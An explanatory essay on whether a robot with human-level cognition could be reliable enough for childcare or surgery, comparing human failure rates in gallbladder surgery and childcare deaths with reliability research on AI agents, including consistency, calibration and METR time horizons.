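# Whether a robot with human-level cognition would be reliable enough for childcare or surgery

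## What the question asks

A robot with human-level cognition is a still-hypothetical machine that could reason, perceive and learn as well as a competent adult. The question is whether people could rely on one to look after a small child or operate on a patient. It is partly about artificial intelligence and partly about reliability engineering, which estimates how often equipment fails and looks for ways to make it fail less. People already trust human carers and surgeons, who sometimes make mistakes. A robot that could think as well as they do may seem to deserve the same trust.

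Tesla is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus. In January 2026, on the podcast *Moonshots*, the physician and engineer Peter Diamandis asked Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, when Optimus would be a better surgeon than the best surgeons. Musk answered "three years", according to The Independent's *Elon Musk says AI surgeons will be better than humans*. He said this would be "at scale", with probably more Optimus robots that are great surgeons than there are surgeons on Earth. His reasons, as Fortune (2026) reported them, were that great surgeons are scarce and that doctors take very long to train and "make mistakes".

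Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, told The Independent, "That claim is not credible." He thought that human bodies vary too much "to permit accurate programming", and that researchers would need years of comparing outcomes to show that a robot was equal to a surgeon. The remark about programming does not fit Optimus well, because Tesla trains the robot on demonstrations and practice rather than writing a rule for every case. Variation is still a problem for a robot that learns, but the problem is whether it has trained on enough cases. The point about comparing outcomes applies however the robot acquired its skill. Caplan also said that robots still cannot drive taxis through city streets safely and that surgery is just as hard. Tesla already runs robotaxis in several US cities, as Euronews (2026) noted, so that comparison now depends on how safe such cars are.

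Musk has been vaguer about childcare. At Davos, also in January 2026, he asked "who wouldn't want a robot to, assuming it's very safe, watch over your kids", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. On 18 November 2026 he told a summit that Optimus could eventually serve as a tutor or a babysitter. Mancini's *Elon Musk Says 'Pretty Much Everyone's Going to Want One'* paraphrases this remark and gives no date for when this might happen. In the same talk Musk said that no humanoid robot can yet take a dirty plate, wipe it, wash it, dry it and put it away.

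People were promising robots for childcare before Tesla existed. In *The New Humanoids*, an episode of their podcast on human-robot interaction, Bartneck and Allan (2024) play a 1966 BBC clip about a robot housemaid called Mabel, "both babysitter and burglar alarm". Its inventor, Meredith Thring, had a half-scale model and said he needed only a million pounds to build a working prototype. As far as Bartneck and Allan know, he never got the money or built it. Sixty years of such promises are a good reason to discount predicted dates, but they have little bearing on how well such a robot would do the job once built.

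### Capability, reliability and safety

Musk told the Davos audience that Tesla would sell Optimus to the public once the company was confident of "very high reliability, very high safety" and a wide range of functions. Engineers treat these as separate conditions.

Capability is what a system can do on a good attempt. An amateur cook who has made one perfect soufflé has the capability to make one. Most films of robots are evidence of capability. Robert Riener, a professor of robotics at ETH Zurich, told Bartneck and Allan that the robots of Boston Dynamics, a company known for its acrobatic machines, need several attempts before they move as they do in its films. He did not consider this faking, but a viewer who sees only the last attempt can't tell how often the earlier ones failed.

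Reliability is the probability that a system does its task correctly over a stated time or number of attempts, under stated conditions. A car that starts on 99 winter mornings out of 100 has a reliability of 0.99 per start, for a car of that age in that climate. Its reliability over a hundred starts is much lower. If the starts are independent, the chance that none of them fails is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

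The failure rate is the number of failures per hour of operation, or per task when the work comes in separate tasks. A lift that sticks twice in 10,000 trips has a failure rate of 0.0002 per trip. For continuous work with a constant failure rate λ per hour, the reliability over t hours is e^(−λt). Counting failures requires first defining what a failure is. A babysitter can fail by burning the toast or by losing sight of a toddler beside a pond, but a rate that counts both together is no use to a parent.

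A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm, such as a pan of hot oil with its handle sticking out over the edge of the stove. Most pans left like this hurt nobody. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, whether or not the task succeeds. A kettle that switches itself off when it has boiled dry is safe in this respect, even though it provides no hot water.

A machine can be safe or reliable without being both. A robot mower that stops whenever a wheel slips is safe but unreliable, since it hurts no one but doesn't finish the lawn. An old table fan with no guard over its blades is reliable but unsafe, because it starts every time and will cut any finger that reaches in. A childcare robot could also be reliable but unsafe. Suppose a parent tells it to give a two-year-old some grapes whenever she is hungry, and every day it promptly brings her whole grapes. It has followed the instruction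 with perfect reliability, but the child could choke.

### What "human-level cognition" could mean

Fortune describes artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI "with human-level cognitive abilities", which leaves open whose abilities and how to measure them. An average adult's abilities would be enough for an evening's babysitting, which families often entrust to people with no special training, but not for removing an appendix. A trained professional is a better standard for surgery, but a machine could in principle have a surgeon's knowledge and lack the common sense a babysitter uses to work out why a child in the next room has gone quiet.

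A third possibility is to call a machine human-level when it scores as people do on exams. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued against this in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today* (2018). His example was a program by Jim Slagle, a doctoral student at MIT, that outperformed MIT undergraduates on first-year calculus in 1961 but could do very little else. Examiners take for granted that a person who passes a calculus exam has also acquired a good deal of general competence. That is almost certainly true of a person, but it may not be true of a machine with the same score. AI has advanced a great deal since 2018, and several things Brooks listed as beyond it now look dated. Higher scores do not answer his argument, however, because it concerns what a score proves.

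In this report, human-level cognition means the ability to reason, perceive and learn as well as a competent adult. The definition includes learning because most competent adults cannot perform surgery, but some could after years of training, and the robot could go through equivalent training. The definition does not cover the robot's body or how often the robot makes mistakes.

No robot with human-level cognition exists. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts Tesla's Optimus Robot Will Wash, Dry and Put Away* reports that a person was remotely controlling Tesla's next-generation Optimus when it handed out snack packets at a conference in Austin in November 2026. In an interview reported in Teslarati's *Why Elon Musk’s target date for buying an Optimus robot is harder*, Musk calls the fine motor skills of the hands "shockingly difficult". Evidence from present machines, including the surgical robots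 that have performed parts of operations by themselves in experiments, therefore bears on the question only indirectly. Evidence about mechanical failures should carry over better than evidence about errors of judgment. If a robot drops a cup because it misjudged what the cup was, a smarter robot might not drop it, but intelligence alone would not prevent a drop caused by a worn gear. Will Jackson, who has sold humanoid robots for twenty years, made a similar point about hardware when he told Bartneck and Allan that no amount of AI would make a brick fly.

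### A job in place of an exam

In the Turing test, the best-known test of machine intelligence, a machine passes if people who converse with it in writing cannot tell it from a person. Brooks complained in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test* that stupid chatbots had done well on it, and proposed that a machine should instead have to hold down a job. His two candidates were a software-only planner that would design a hospital's dialysis ward and a robot that would live with an old man and care for him for ten or twenty years. Each had to be "as good as one could expect a person to be in similar circumstances".

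Much of what Brooks asked of the elder-care robot requires understanding people rather than strength or dexterity. It has to know who is in the house and who should not be, and work out what Rodney means by "the red thing over there" once he has begun to forget nouns. It has to judge when pushing him to do something for himself is good for him and when it is unkind. It also has to get him in and out of bed, and later on and off the toilet, which means lifting a frail person who may not cooperate and deciding in a split second which movements will not hurt or frighten him. It must also handle private matters, such as whether to tell Rodney's children about wet pyjamas when he has asked it not to. Brooks expected early versions to follow fixed rules in such cases, and a robot as intelligent as a person to weigh the case and explain its decision.

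This is a far better test than an exam here because the work closely resembles childcare, although Rodney gradually loses the ability to give clear instructions and a child has yet to develop it. Brooks listed what the robot must be able to do, but he gave no figure for how often it might drop Rodney, which a family would want to know.

### An operation and an afternoon at home

Surgery and childcare are useful test cases because they differ in almost everything that matters to an engineer. An operation usually lasts hours and childcare lasts years, so the same failure rate produces very different risks. If a robot averaged one serious failure per 10,000 hours in both jobs, the chance of a serious failure during a three-hour operation would be about 0.03%. A child in its care for forty hours a week would spend about 10,000 hours there over five years, and the chance of at least one serious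 failure in that time would be about 63%.

Childcare also involves a range of situations that is harder to limit. In a planned operation, the patient lies still in a room prepared for a defined purpose, and the surgeon usually has scans. Surgery as a whole is enormously varied. Caplan lists specialities from cardiac to paediatric, and he thought that some surgery, such as burn and trauma repair, "borders on art". Still, a hospital could license a robot for only one procedure. A babysitter's job can't be restricted to one task in the same way, because a napping child may wake up, find a battery behind the sofa, let the dog out or develop a fever, and whoever is in charge has to deal with it.

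Other professionals watch during surgery, and a nurse or an anaesthetist can speak up or call for help. A babysitter looks after a child because the parents are away, and even if they were watching through a camera, they could not catch a child who fell off a chair.

The last difference is how far the person in care can object. A patient under general anaesthetic cannot object, but she has usually agreed to the operation beforehand, knowing some of the risks, and could have refused. A baby can only cry, and a toddler can protest loudly but often does so over baths, car seats and coats, so a caregiver who stopped at every protest would put the child in danger. Neither a baby nor a toddler can describe in any detail afterwards what went wrong while the parents were out.

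### The argument from human equivalence

Musk predicts robots that are better than the best surgeons. A more modest claim would be enough to justify using them, namely that they are as good as the people who do the work now. The case for trusting a robot on those grounds, the argument from human equivalence, has four premises:

1. People do these tasks at a failure rate that society accepts.
2. A robot with human-level cognition would judge and attend as reliably as they do.
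3. Its body would carry out its decisions as reliably as theirs.
4. A robot with the same failure rate deserves the same trust.

If all four are true, a robot with human-level cognition deserves the trust people now give to a surgeon or a babysitter. If one is false, the conclusion might still be true, but it would need other support.

The first premise sets the human baseline, which is the failure rate of the people who do the task now. The second and third are meant to show that the robot's failure rate is no higher. Suppose that every failure comes from either a lapse of judgement or attention or a fault in carrying out a sound decision, and never from both. Then the overall failure rate is the sum of the two rates, and a robot that does no worse than a person on either count does no worse overall. A robot with a clumsier body could also match a person overall if its judgement failed seldom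 enough to make up the difference, though the argument as it stands does not rely on this. A defender of robot babysitters may well want to rely on it, but would then have to show that the robot's judgement is better than a person's, which human-level cognition does not guarantee.

The fourth premise is a different kind of claim. It concerns what people owe each other when they entrust someone to a stranger, and a count of failures could not settle it alone. Anyone can check the first premise without waiting for a robot to be built.

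## How often people fail at surgery and childcare

Human failure rates are much better known for surgery than for childcare. Hospitals record every operation, and some countries pool those records in national registers, so researchers can estimate fairly precisely how often surgeons fail at common procedures. Nobody keeps comparable records of babysitters, and the best estimates by type of childcare are about twenty years old.

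### Removing a gallbladder

Surgeons remove the gallbladder, a small pouch under the liver that stores bile, when gallstones cause pain or infection. They usually operate through keyhole incisions. To free the gallbladder, they close and cut the short duct that joins it to the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. Surgeons most fear damaging the main duct, which sometimes happens because they mistake it for the short one. A patient with a badly damaged main duct may need major surgery to rebuild it.

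In *Relationship between surgical volume and outcomes in elective and acute cholecystectomy*, Blohm, Sandblom and colleagues (2022) analysed 154,934 gallbladder removals from a Swedish register that covers about 95% of these operations. Surgeons injured a bile duct in 0.3% of planned operations and 0.4% of emergency ones. Within 30 days, 0.05% of the planned patients and 0.33% of the emergency patients had died, though these figures include deaths that had nothing to do with the surgeon. Some kind of complication, such as a wound infection, occurred in 8.5% of planned operations. The target for a robot surgeon doing planned operations could therefore be one failure in 12 if its makers count every complication, or one in 2,000 if they count only deaths.

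Other large studies give similar figures for bile duct injury. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* reports a rate of 0.23% for ordinary keyhole operations, ranging from 0.15% in low-risk patients to 0.33% in high-risk ones. A review, *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, puts major injuries at 0.1% of planned operations and 0.3% of emergency ones, and all injuries at 0.4% and 0.8%, respectively.

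Injury rates from smaller or more specialised studies can differ widely. The meta-analysis *Risk factors and mitigating measures associated with bile duct injury during cholecystectomy* lists rates from 0.09% to 3.28%. The lowest comes from 572,223 British patients and includes only injuries that needed reconstruction. The highest comes from 183 New Zealand patients, all of whom had needed stones cleared from the bile duct beforehand, and represents six injured patients. Using the New Zealand study as the baseline would make a robot look safer, because it would allow 36 times as many injuries as the British study.

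Practice makes some difference. In planned operations, the odds of injuring a bile duct were 1.41 times as high for Swedish surgeons who did nine or fewer operations a year as for those who did more than 33, and 1.58 times as high for those who did 10 to 19. In acute operations, Blohm and colleagues found no clear difference between surgeons. In both planned and acute surgery, hospitals that did 137 to 210 operations a year had about twice the odds of the busiest hospitals.

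Individual surgeons may differ more than these group averages do, but the injury is so rare that it is hard to tell. At a rate of 0.3%, a surgeon who removes 33 gallbladders a year will injure about one duct every ten years on average, so a poor surgeon can easily go years without injuring one, and a good surgeon can have a bad year. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* cites an estimate that between a third and a half of surgeons in the United States and British Columbia have caused a major injury, usually once or twice.

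### The wrong side or the wrong patient

Hospitals use the term "never events" for certain errors that should be entirely preventable, such as leaving a swab inside the patient or operating on the wrong part of the body. *National Practitioner Data Bank malpractice payment reports related to surgical never events* (Bettis, Tran and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review with a median of 0.09 wrong-site procedures per 10,000, or about one in 110,000. *Urology never events in the United Kingdom* (Loyala, Ang and colleagues, 2024) found 95 never events of all kinds in a decade in which urologists performed 7.14 million operations, or about one per 75,000 operations. In 29 of them, someone had put a stent, a small tube that keeps urine flowing from the kidney, in the wrong place.

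NHS England's *Never Events framework consultation 2024* (2026) gives a provisional count of 166 cases of "wrong-site surgery" in the year to March 2026. The label also covers procedures other than surgery. Only six cases were incisions on the wrong side or site, while 38 were nerve blocks and 30 were injections. The report does not give the total number of procedures, so it can't be used to calculate a rate.

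### Deaths in childcare

The sociologists Wrigley and Dreby built their own dataset for *Fatalities and the Organization of Child Care in the United States, 1985–2003* because no American agency was collecting one. They searched newspapers, court cases and the records of seven states, and found 1,362 deaths. They left out care by relatives, deaths from natural causes and sudden infant death syndrome (the unexplained death of a baby, usually during sleep). For children under five, they divided the number of deaths between 1993 and 2003 by the sum of each year's enrollment, which gives a rate per child-year, meaning one child enrolled for one year.

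Overall, 0.71 children died per 100,000 child-years. The rate was 0.11 in childcare centres, 1.58 in family day care (where the carer looks after children in her own home), and 2.06 with a nanny or sitter in the child's home. Babies under one died at a much higher rate than older children, with 3.06 deaths per 100,000 child-years across all types of care and 4.27 in family day care.

Most of the gap between centres and private homes comes from violence. Over the whole period, Wrigley and Dreby found five violent deaths in centres and 507 in private homes. Carers were responsible for 91% of the violent deaths of babies in private homes, and the most common cause was shaking, typically by someone who could not get the baby to stop crying. The main accidental causes across all types of care were drowning (127 deaths), fire (101) and suffocation (99). In one typical case, a 22-month-old in Michigan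 drowned in an ornamental pond while his carer was making lunch for six children. She thought he had been out of her sight for about five minutes, but medical tests showed he had been in the water for at least half an hour.

Parents are the hardest group to measure, because official death counts do not usually separate out deaths that happened in a parent's care. The closest substitute is the death rate for all children, wherever they were. The Georgia Department of Early Care and Learning put deaths from external causes, which include accidents and violence, at 18.4 per 100,000 a year for children under five in the mid-2000s. *Drowning Among Children 1–4 Years of Age in California, 2017–2021* reports drowning rates of 2.2 to 2.5 per 100,000, with about two-thirds of the deaths in pools. *Foster Care and Child Maltreatment Mortality Rates in the US* puts deaths from abuse and neglect at 2.0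 to 2.8 per 100,000 children of all ages between 2010 and 2023. Wrigley and Dreby cite federal figures showing that one or both parents were responsible for nearly four-fifths of such deaths in 2003.

Newer figures for paid care exist because a 2014 law made American states publish them. The 19th's *Is your state reporting child care deaths, serious injuries and abuse?* (2024) found that states usually have fewer than ten deaths each a year. In their latest yearly reports, Tennessee, New Mexico and South Carolina had no deaths in licensed centres, which have room for about 435,000 children combined. At Wrigley and Dreby's rate for centres, that many children would have about one death every two years, so a single year without any does not show that the rate has improved. The Florida Department of Children and Families' *Child Abuse in Child Care Programs* (2026) reports 16 deaths in eight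 years. Florida has roughly 980,000 places, mostly in centres, so that is about 0.2 deaths per 100,000 places a year. These reports mainly cover licensed providers and include little data on sitters who work in the child's home, whose job a household robot would be most likely to take.

### From a year to an hour

A yearly death rate in childcare has to become an hourly one before anyone can compare it with a machine's failure rate. Wrigley and Dreby's overall rate of 0.71 per 100,000 child-years is 0.0000071 deaths per child-year. A child in full-time care spends about 2,000 hours a year there, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. Dividing 0.0000071 by 2,000 gives 3.55 × 10⁻⁹, or about 3.6 deaths per billion hours. The same calculation for each type of care gives:

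| Care of children under five | Deaths per 100,000 child-years | Deaths per billion hours | Hours per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.11 | 0.55 | 1.8 billion |
| Carer's home | 1.58 | 7.9 | 127 million |
| Sitter in the child's home | 2.06 | 10.3 | 97 million |
| All types | 0.71 | 3.6 | 282 million |
| All types, babies under one | 3.06 | 15.3 | 65 million |

The hourly rates in the table assume that each child spends 2,000 hours a year in care. If the true figure were 1,000, every rate would double. The rates are also per child-hour, not per hour the carer works. A woman who looks after four children provides four child-hours of care in every hour she works, so her rate per working hour is four times the one in the table.

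Converting Georgia's figure for all children in the same way, but over all 8,760 hours in a year, gives about 21 deaths per billion hours, six times the overall rate in paid care. Children spend most of those hours with their families, so parents are probably no safer per hour than paid carers. The size of the gap is much less certain, because Georgia's figure comes from death records while Wrigley and Dreby relied largely on newspapers, and because families take children on far more car journeys than carers do.

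The baseline death rate is much higher in surgery than in childcare. About one patient in 2,000 dies within 30 days of a planned gallbladder operation, which surgeons and patients regard as safe. No parent would accept that risk for an evening with a babysitter. At the sitter's rate in the table, a child dies in about one four-hour evening in 24 million, a rate far too low for a short trial of a robot to confirm. Patients accept the higher risk because they are ill and expect the operation to help them, whereas a child left with a sitter was safe to begin with.

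### What the counts miss

Wrigley and Dreby call their figures a lower bound because they could have missed deaths that reached neither the newspapers nor the courts. Official figures are also incomplete. The 19th found that California published no figures for serious injuries and that Hawaii had published none since 2016, partly because the state had not decided what counted as a serious injury. The Alabama Department of Human Resources (2026) has no figure for serious injuries in 2025 because "the archived data is irretrievable".

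States that publish serious injuries in childcare hardly count the same thing. The Tennessee Department of Human Services' *Capacity, Serious Injuries, Substantiated Instances of Child Abuse, and Child Fatalities* lists 902 serious injuries for 185,081 places in licensed centres, or 487 per 100,000 places in a year. The New Mexico Early Childhood Education and Care Department's *Serious Injuries and Death Report* (2026), which includes any illness or injury that needs treatment by a medical professional, gives a rate of 254. The SC Division of Early Care and Education's *2025 Child Deaths and Child Serious Injuries in Child Care Facilities* (2026) gives 154. The Missouri Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Missouri Childhood Death and Serious Injury Report 2025* (2025) gives 76 injuries among more than 150,000 children, or about 50 per 100,000. Florida had 18 injuries in its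 2024/25 financial year, fewer than two per 100,000 places. Tennessee's rate is about 250 times Florida's, a gap surely too large to reflect differences in safety alone. Even Tennessee's rate amounts to one serious injury in about 410,000 hours. A robot that had one serious failure in 10,000 hours, and hurt a child each time, would have a rate about 40 times as high.

Surgical errors can also go unrecorded, and surgeons sometimes don't notice them. In *Surgical Repair of Bile Duct Injuries Due to Cholecystectomy*, Plahuta, Turk and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 bile duct injuries treated at a Slovenian hospital. Surgeons had noticed only 34% of them during the original operation. In *Rates of Serious Surgical Errors in California and Plans to Prevent Recurrence*, Cohen, Lui and colleagues (2021) found one never event per 200,000 operations. About two-thirds of these were objects left inside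 the patient, or one in about 300,000 operations. That rate is about forty times lower than the median of one in 7,600 in the review that Bettis and colleagues cite, most likely because Cohen and colleagues used reports of state penalties, and many errors never lead to a penalty.

An average rate also combines people whose risks are very different. In *Safety of Cholecystectomy in Nonagenarians*, a review of 1,223 patients aged 90 or over, 5.4% died within 30 days of having their gallbladders removed, even though doctors had selected them for their fitness. A robot that operated only on healthy forty-year-olds could beat the national average and still do worse than human surgeons do with similar patients. A childcare robot would have the same advantage if it didn't look after babies.

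Near misses are rarely recorded. Wrigley and Dreby found 524 in childcare, mostly through newspaper stories. Of these, 22% involved lost children and 9% involved children left alone in vehicles. If a toddler walks up to a pond and then wanders off, no one may know. A robot with cameras would record every such moment, so it could look far more careless than a sitter who had just as many. Comparing injuries and deaths would be fairer, but they are so rare that the comparison would take much longer.

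### Colleagues, checklists and licences

Wrigley and Dreby cite research that found "striking similarities" between carers in centres and those in private homes, many of whom move back and forth between the two. Yet the death rate among children with sitters in their own homes was about 19 times the rate in centres. Wrigley and Dreby considered whether differences between families explained the gap, but found poor and rich families using every type of care. Better care in centres did not seem to explain it either, since other researchers had found that carers in private homes were warmer and more responsive to babies. Licensing could not explain all of it, because babies died at least 2.4 times as often in licensed family day care as in centres.

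Their explanation is that a centre supervises its staff and gives them relief. In Delaware, a substitute worker punched a toddler in the stomach. A colleague reported her to the director, who called the police. Meanwhile, the worker told another colleague that she couldn't take any more and went home. A sitter alone in a house has no colleague to report her or take the baby. Staff in centres also have more training, and the data cannot separate its effect from that of having colleagues. But training alone does not easily explain why there is almost no fatal violence in centres, including bad ones.

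Colleagues can also make people less careful. Heatstroke in a parked vehicle, after staff had forgotten a child there, was the only cause of death with a higher rate in centres than in private homes. When children from centres drowned, several adults were usually watching the group and none of them noticed. Adding a second observer to a robot would help only if someone had made clear who was responsible for watching.

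Surgery relies on the same kind of support. Surgeons train for years under seniors who can take over, and they need a licence to practise. *Factors contributing to preventing operating room “never events”* attributes these errors to both the surgeon and working conditions, such as workload and poor communication. It describes two standard safeguards, a team checklist and a count of every item used. California's regulators seem to take a similar view of errors. Of the 129 improvement plans that Cohen and colleagues could read, 92% called for monitoring whether staff followed safety policies, and only 8.5% called for disciplining anyone.

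The first premise of the argument from human equivalence, that people do these tasks at a failure rate society accepts, is therefore true of surgery with a qualification. Society accepts the failure rate of surgeons who work in hospitals with nurses, anaesthetists and checklists, and a robot that replaced only the surgeon would still have most of this support. The premise is less certain for childcare. Parents do hire sitters, but they may have tolerated the failure rate without accepting it. Few can have known that the risk was many times higher than in a centre, since nobody had published a national figure before 2005.

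### How reliable is reliable enough?

A robot might have to match the average person, a careful person, the best person, or the care the patient or child would otherwise get. The same robot could meet one of these standards and fail another.

If robots with the average human failure rate replaced people at random, the total number of deaths and injuries would stay the same, so the average is a natural standard if the aim is to avoid making things worse. But a few very bad carers can raise the average. If one sitter in 100 caused every death and the other 99 never harmed a child, a robot with the average rate would be more dangerous than 99% of sitters, and a family with a good sitter would be worse off switching to the robot.

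A careful person is closer to what parents think they are hiring, and common-law courts use a similar standard to decide whether someone was negligent. The standard is demanding, but ordinary people meet it most days. It is also hard to quantify, because careful carers are hard to identify in advance. Wrigley and Dreby describe a Massachusetts woman who had provided licensed care for nine years without a complaint, and had warm recommendations from parents, when she shook a five-month-old and left him with brain damage.

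Musk's prediction that Optimus will outdo the best surgeons suggests a higher standard still. One argument for this standard is that a manufacturer can copy software, so once one robot operates superbly, there is less excuse for selling a mediocre one. Patients who can choose already look for the best surgeon they can find. But a typical surgeon injures only one duct in a decade, which is too few for anyone to reliably identify the best. Holding robots to this standard would also mean rejecting one that was better than most surgeons, and those surgeons' patients would get worse care than the robot could have given them.

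The remaining standard compares the robot with what would happen without it. Musk's argument from the shortage of great surgeons rests on this standard. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of patients with a gallbladder infection would die without an operation and 1% would die if a robot operated. The robot's death rate would be three times that of Swedish surgeons, who lose 0.33% of acute patients. But for someone with no surgeon within reach, the robot would still cut the risk of death from 5% to 1%, and it would be cruel to refuse it because a surgeon would do better.

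This is a good argument for a lower bar where the shortage is real, but it applies to fewer cases than it seems to. Many planned operations can wait, and some patients can travel, so the robot should often be compared with a surgeon who is available next month. A cheap robot could also prolong the shortage if a health service then trained fewer surgeons, leaving poorer districts with the 1% risk permanently. Companies that sell robots have a financial reason to claim there is a shortage. A regulator could address these objections by allowing the less reliable robot only where no surgeon is available in time, telling patients how its reliability compares with a surgeon's, and withdrawing permission when surgeons arrive.

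*Accidents will happen?*, a study of American childcare rules, estimates that requiring centre directors to have more education reduces accidental injuries but also crowds some children out of care. A strict standard for robots could similarly keep them from families who would have used one. Some of the care those families would fall back on is badly understaffed. In two Nairobi slums, *Predictors of quality of childcare centers in low-income settings* found a median of eight children per carer, and as many as 54, with a third of providers trained in early childhood development. A robot much worse than a good sitter might still be an improvement there, if it were affordable. The case for such a robot is weaker when a couple want to go out to dinner, because they could stay home and look after the child themselves.

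## Whether human-level cognition brings human-level reliability

The second premise of the argument from human equivalence is that a robot with human-level cognition would pay attention and make judgments as reliably as the people who do the work now. The best case for this premise is that a machine with an adult's understanding, but without some human weaknesses, ought to fail less often than an adult does. A machine does not get tired or drunk, and it does not look at a phone while a toddler walks towards a pond. More than a third of the childcare deaths that Wrigley and Dreby found were violent, and nobody has a reason to build a robot that loses its temper.

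People already drive cranes, fly drones and perform surgery by remote control. An AI that could do every job a person can do remotely would therefore have to be good at real-time control, at predicting how objects move, and at continuing to learn. A person with those abilities can operate most unfamiliar machines passably after a few hours and well after some months. An AI with the same abilities should be able to learn to operate most machines too, including a robot body, and its manufacturer could copy what one robot had learned to all the others.

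Human-level cognition is a good reason to expect human-level capability. A robot that had it could surely learn to bath a child, but how often it would leave the child alone in the water is a separate question. Present AI systems give some reason to worry, because they have lapses that tiredness can't explain. METR (2026), a research non-profit that measures how well AI systems complete long tasks, found that language models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them.

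### Four parts of reliability

Suppose two AI systems each complete 60% of their tasks. One always succeeds at the same 60% and always fails at the rest, while the other has a 60% chance of succeeding each time it attempts any task. An employer could give the first system only the tasks it can do, but could never be sure that the second would succeed.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure such differences in AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as browsing the web or changing a database. They drew on aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures kill people, and divided reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, the newest being GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini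 3.5 Flash. Each model was given 165 questions from GAIA, which requires searching the web and handling files, and 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent handles customer service for an airline and must follow its rules on bookings and refunds.

To measure consistency, Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times under the same conditions. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the task's score is (2p − 1)². An agent that approves a valid refund in all five runs scores 1, and one that approves it in three of the five scores only 0.04. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, because the score measures consistency, not capability. All the models scored low. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of solving a task. The agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run, but in a different order. The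 order may not matter in a web search, but a surgeon has to close a duct before cutting it.

To measure robustness, the researchers changed the test conditions and divided the new success rate by the original one, capping the result at 1. They made tools time out or return errors, changed the format of dates and other data, and reworded the instructions the way people type, with typos and abbreviations. Most models coped well with broken tools and new formats, but many still failed more often when the instructions were reworded, even though the meaning was the same. A childcare robot would have to handle such rewording, because parents phrase their instructions slightly differently each time.

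Predictability is whether an agent can tell when it is likely to fail. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, for example if it succeeds at 80% of the tasks where it is 80% confident. It discriminates well if it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that succeeds at 80% of its tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved in customer service but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A childcare robot would need discrimination more than calibration, because it has to decide which coughs to call the parents about.

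Rabanser and colleagues define safety more narrowly than the rest of this report does, by how often an agent breaks a rule and how bad the result is. A language model read the record of each task and graded the severity of any violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). The score is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, so an agent that breaks a rule in 4% of tasks with an average severity of 0.5 scores 0.98. An agent can get this high score even if one of its violations was a disaster, and they kept safety out of their overall score because averaging would hide such cases. Recent models broke far fewer rules than older ones. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

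Over the 24 months, the models became substantially more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only moderately in customer service and barely at all on GAIA. Both sets of tasks are done on a computer, and one set is small, so the gap between accuracy and reliability gains could be quite different on other tasks. The study also tested only machines. People typically get more than 90% of GAIA's questions right, but nobody knows how consistent they would be over five attempts with no memory of the earlier ones. The results are good evidence that reliability can lag behind capability, but they don't show whether the models are less reliable than people of similar ability.

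### Seventeen steps to bedtime

Small error rates matter more when a task has more steps. Suppose that putting a child to bed takes 17 steps, from running the bath to closing the stair gate, and that a robot gets each step right 99% of the time. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance that all 17 go right is 0.99^17, or about 84%, so about one bedtime in six would include an error.

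If the robot notices and repairs nine errors out of ten, for example by going back to close a stair gate it left open, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error. The chance of a bedtime with no lasting error then rises to 0.999^17, or about 98%. In general, if p is the chance of an error at each step and r is the share of errors the robot repairs, the chance of completing n steps without a lasting error is (1 − p(1 − r))^n. Over an eight-hour day with one step a minute, or 480 steps, a robot with a 1% error rate that repaired none of its errors would have less than a 1% chance of finishing without a lasting error. Repairing nine errors in ten would raise this to 62%, and repairing 99 in 100 to 95%.

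Under the formula, making a tenth as many errors would help exactly as much as repairing nine in ten, but recovery has a practical advantage. To avoid an error, a robot has to get the particular step right, whereas a single check can catch errors with many different causes. A carer who feels the bathwater before putting the baby in will notice that it is too hot whether she turned the wrong tap, the boiler is faulty or an older child has been playing with the controls, even if she foresaw none of these.

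People seem to be reliable largely because they recover from their slips and because most slips do no harm. METR mentions research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts, though it used the figure only for a rough model. At that rate, a sitter who looks after one child and does one simple thing a minute will slip roughly every two or three hours. By Wrigley and Dreby's count, there is about one death for every 97 million hours a child spends with a sitter. That would be 29 million to 58 million slips per death. A robot that slipped no more often than a person could therefore still be far more dangerous if it was worse at noticing its slips or if more of them were harmful.

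Some errors can't be undone. A factory can scrap a badly made part, but a robot that drops a baby can't reverse the fall. Surgeons can rebuild a severed bile duct, but only with another major operation. Suppose an error at one of the 17 bedtime steps can't be repaired, while the robot can still repair nine in ten errors at the other 16. The chance of success falls only slightly, to 97.4%, but that one step accounts for nearly two-fifths of the failures. First-time accuracy matters most at such steps, so a well-designed robot would slow down and check before taking them.

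Recovery also depends on noticing the error in time. A robot that mistakes the main bile duct for the short one may well make the same mistake when it checks its work. Human surgeons at first missed most of the bile duct injuries in Plahuta and colleagues' study, so expecting a robot to repair nine in ten such errors would be very optimistic. A carer who takes half an hour to notice that a child has fallen into a pond will be far too late to help.

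### Half the time and four times in five

Real tasks do not divide into equal, independent steps. METR directly measures how success falls as tasks get longer. It takes a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records or estimates how long a human expert needs for each. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon means the model is predicted to have an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours, however quickly the model works.

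METR fits a curve to each model's results, giving the probability of success at a task of length t as 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed four times in five, is h × (1/4)^(1/β). When success falls gradually, the 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon.

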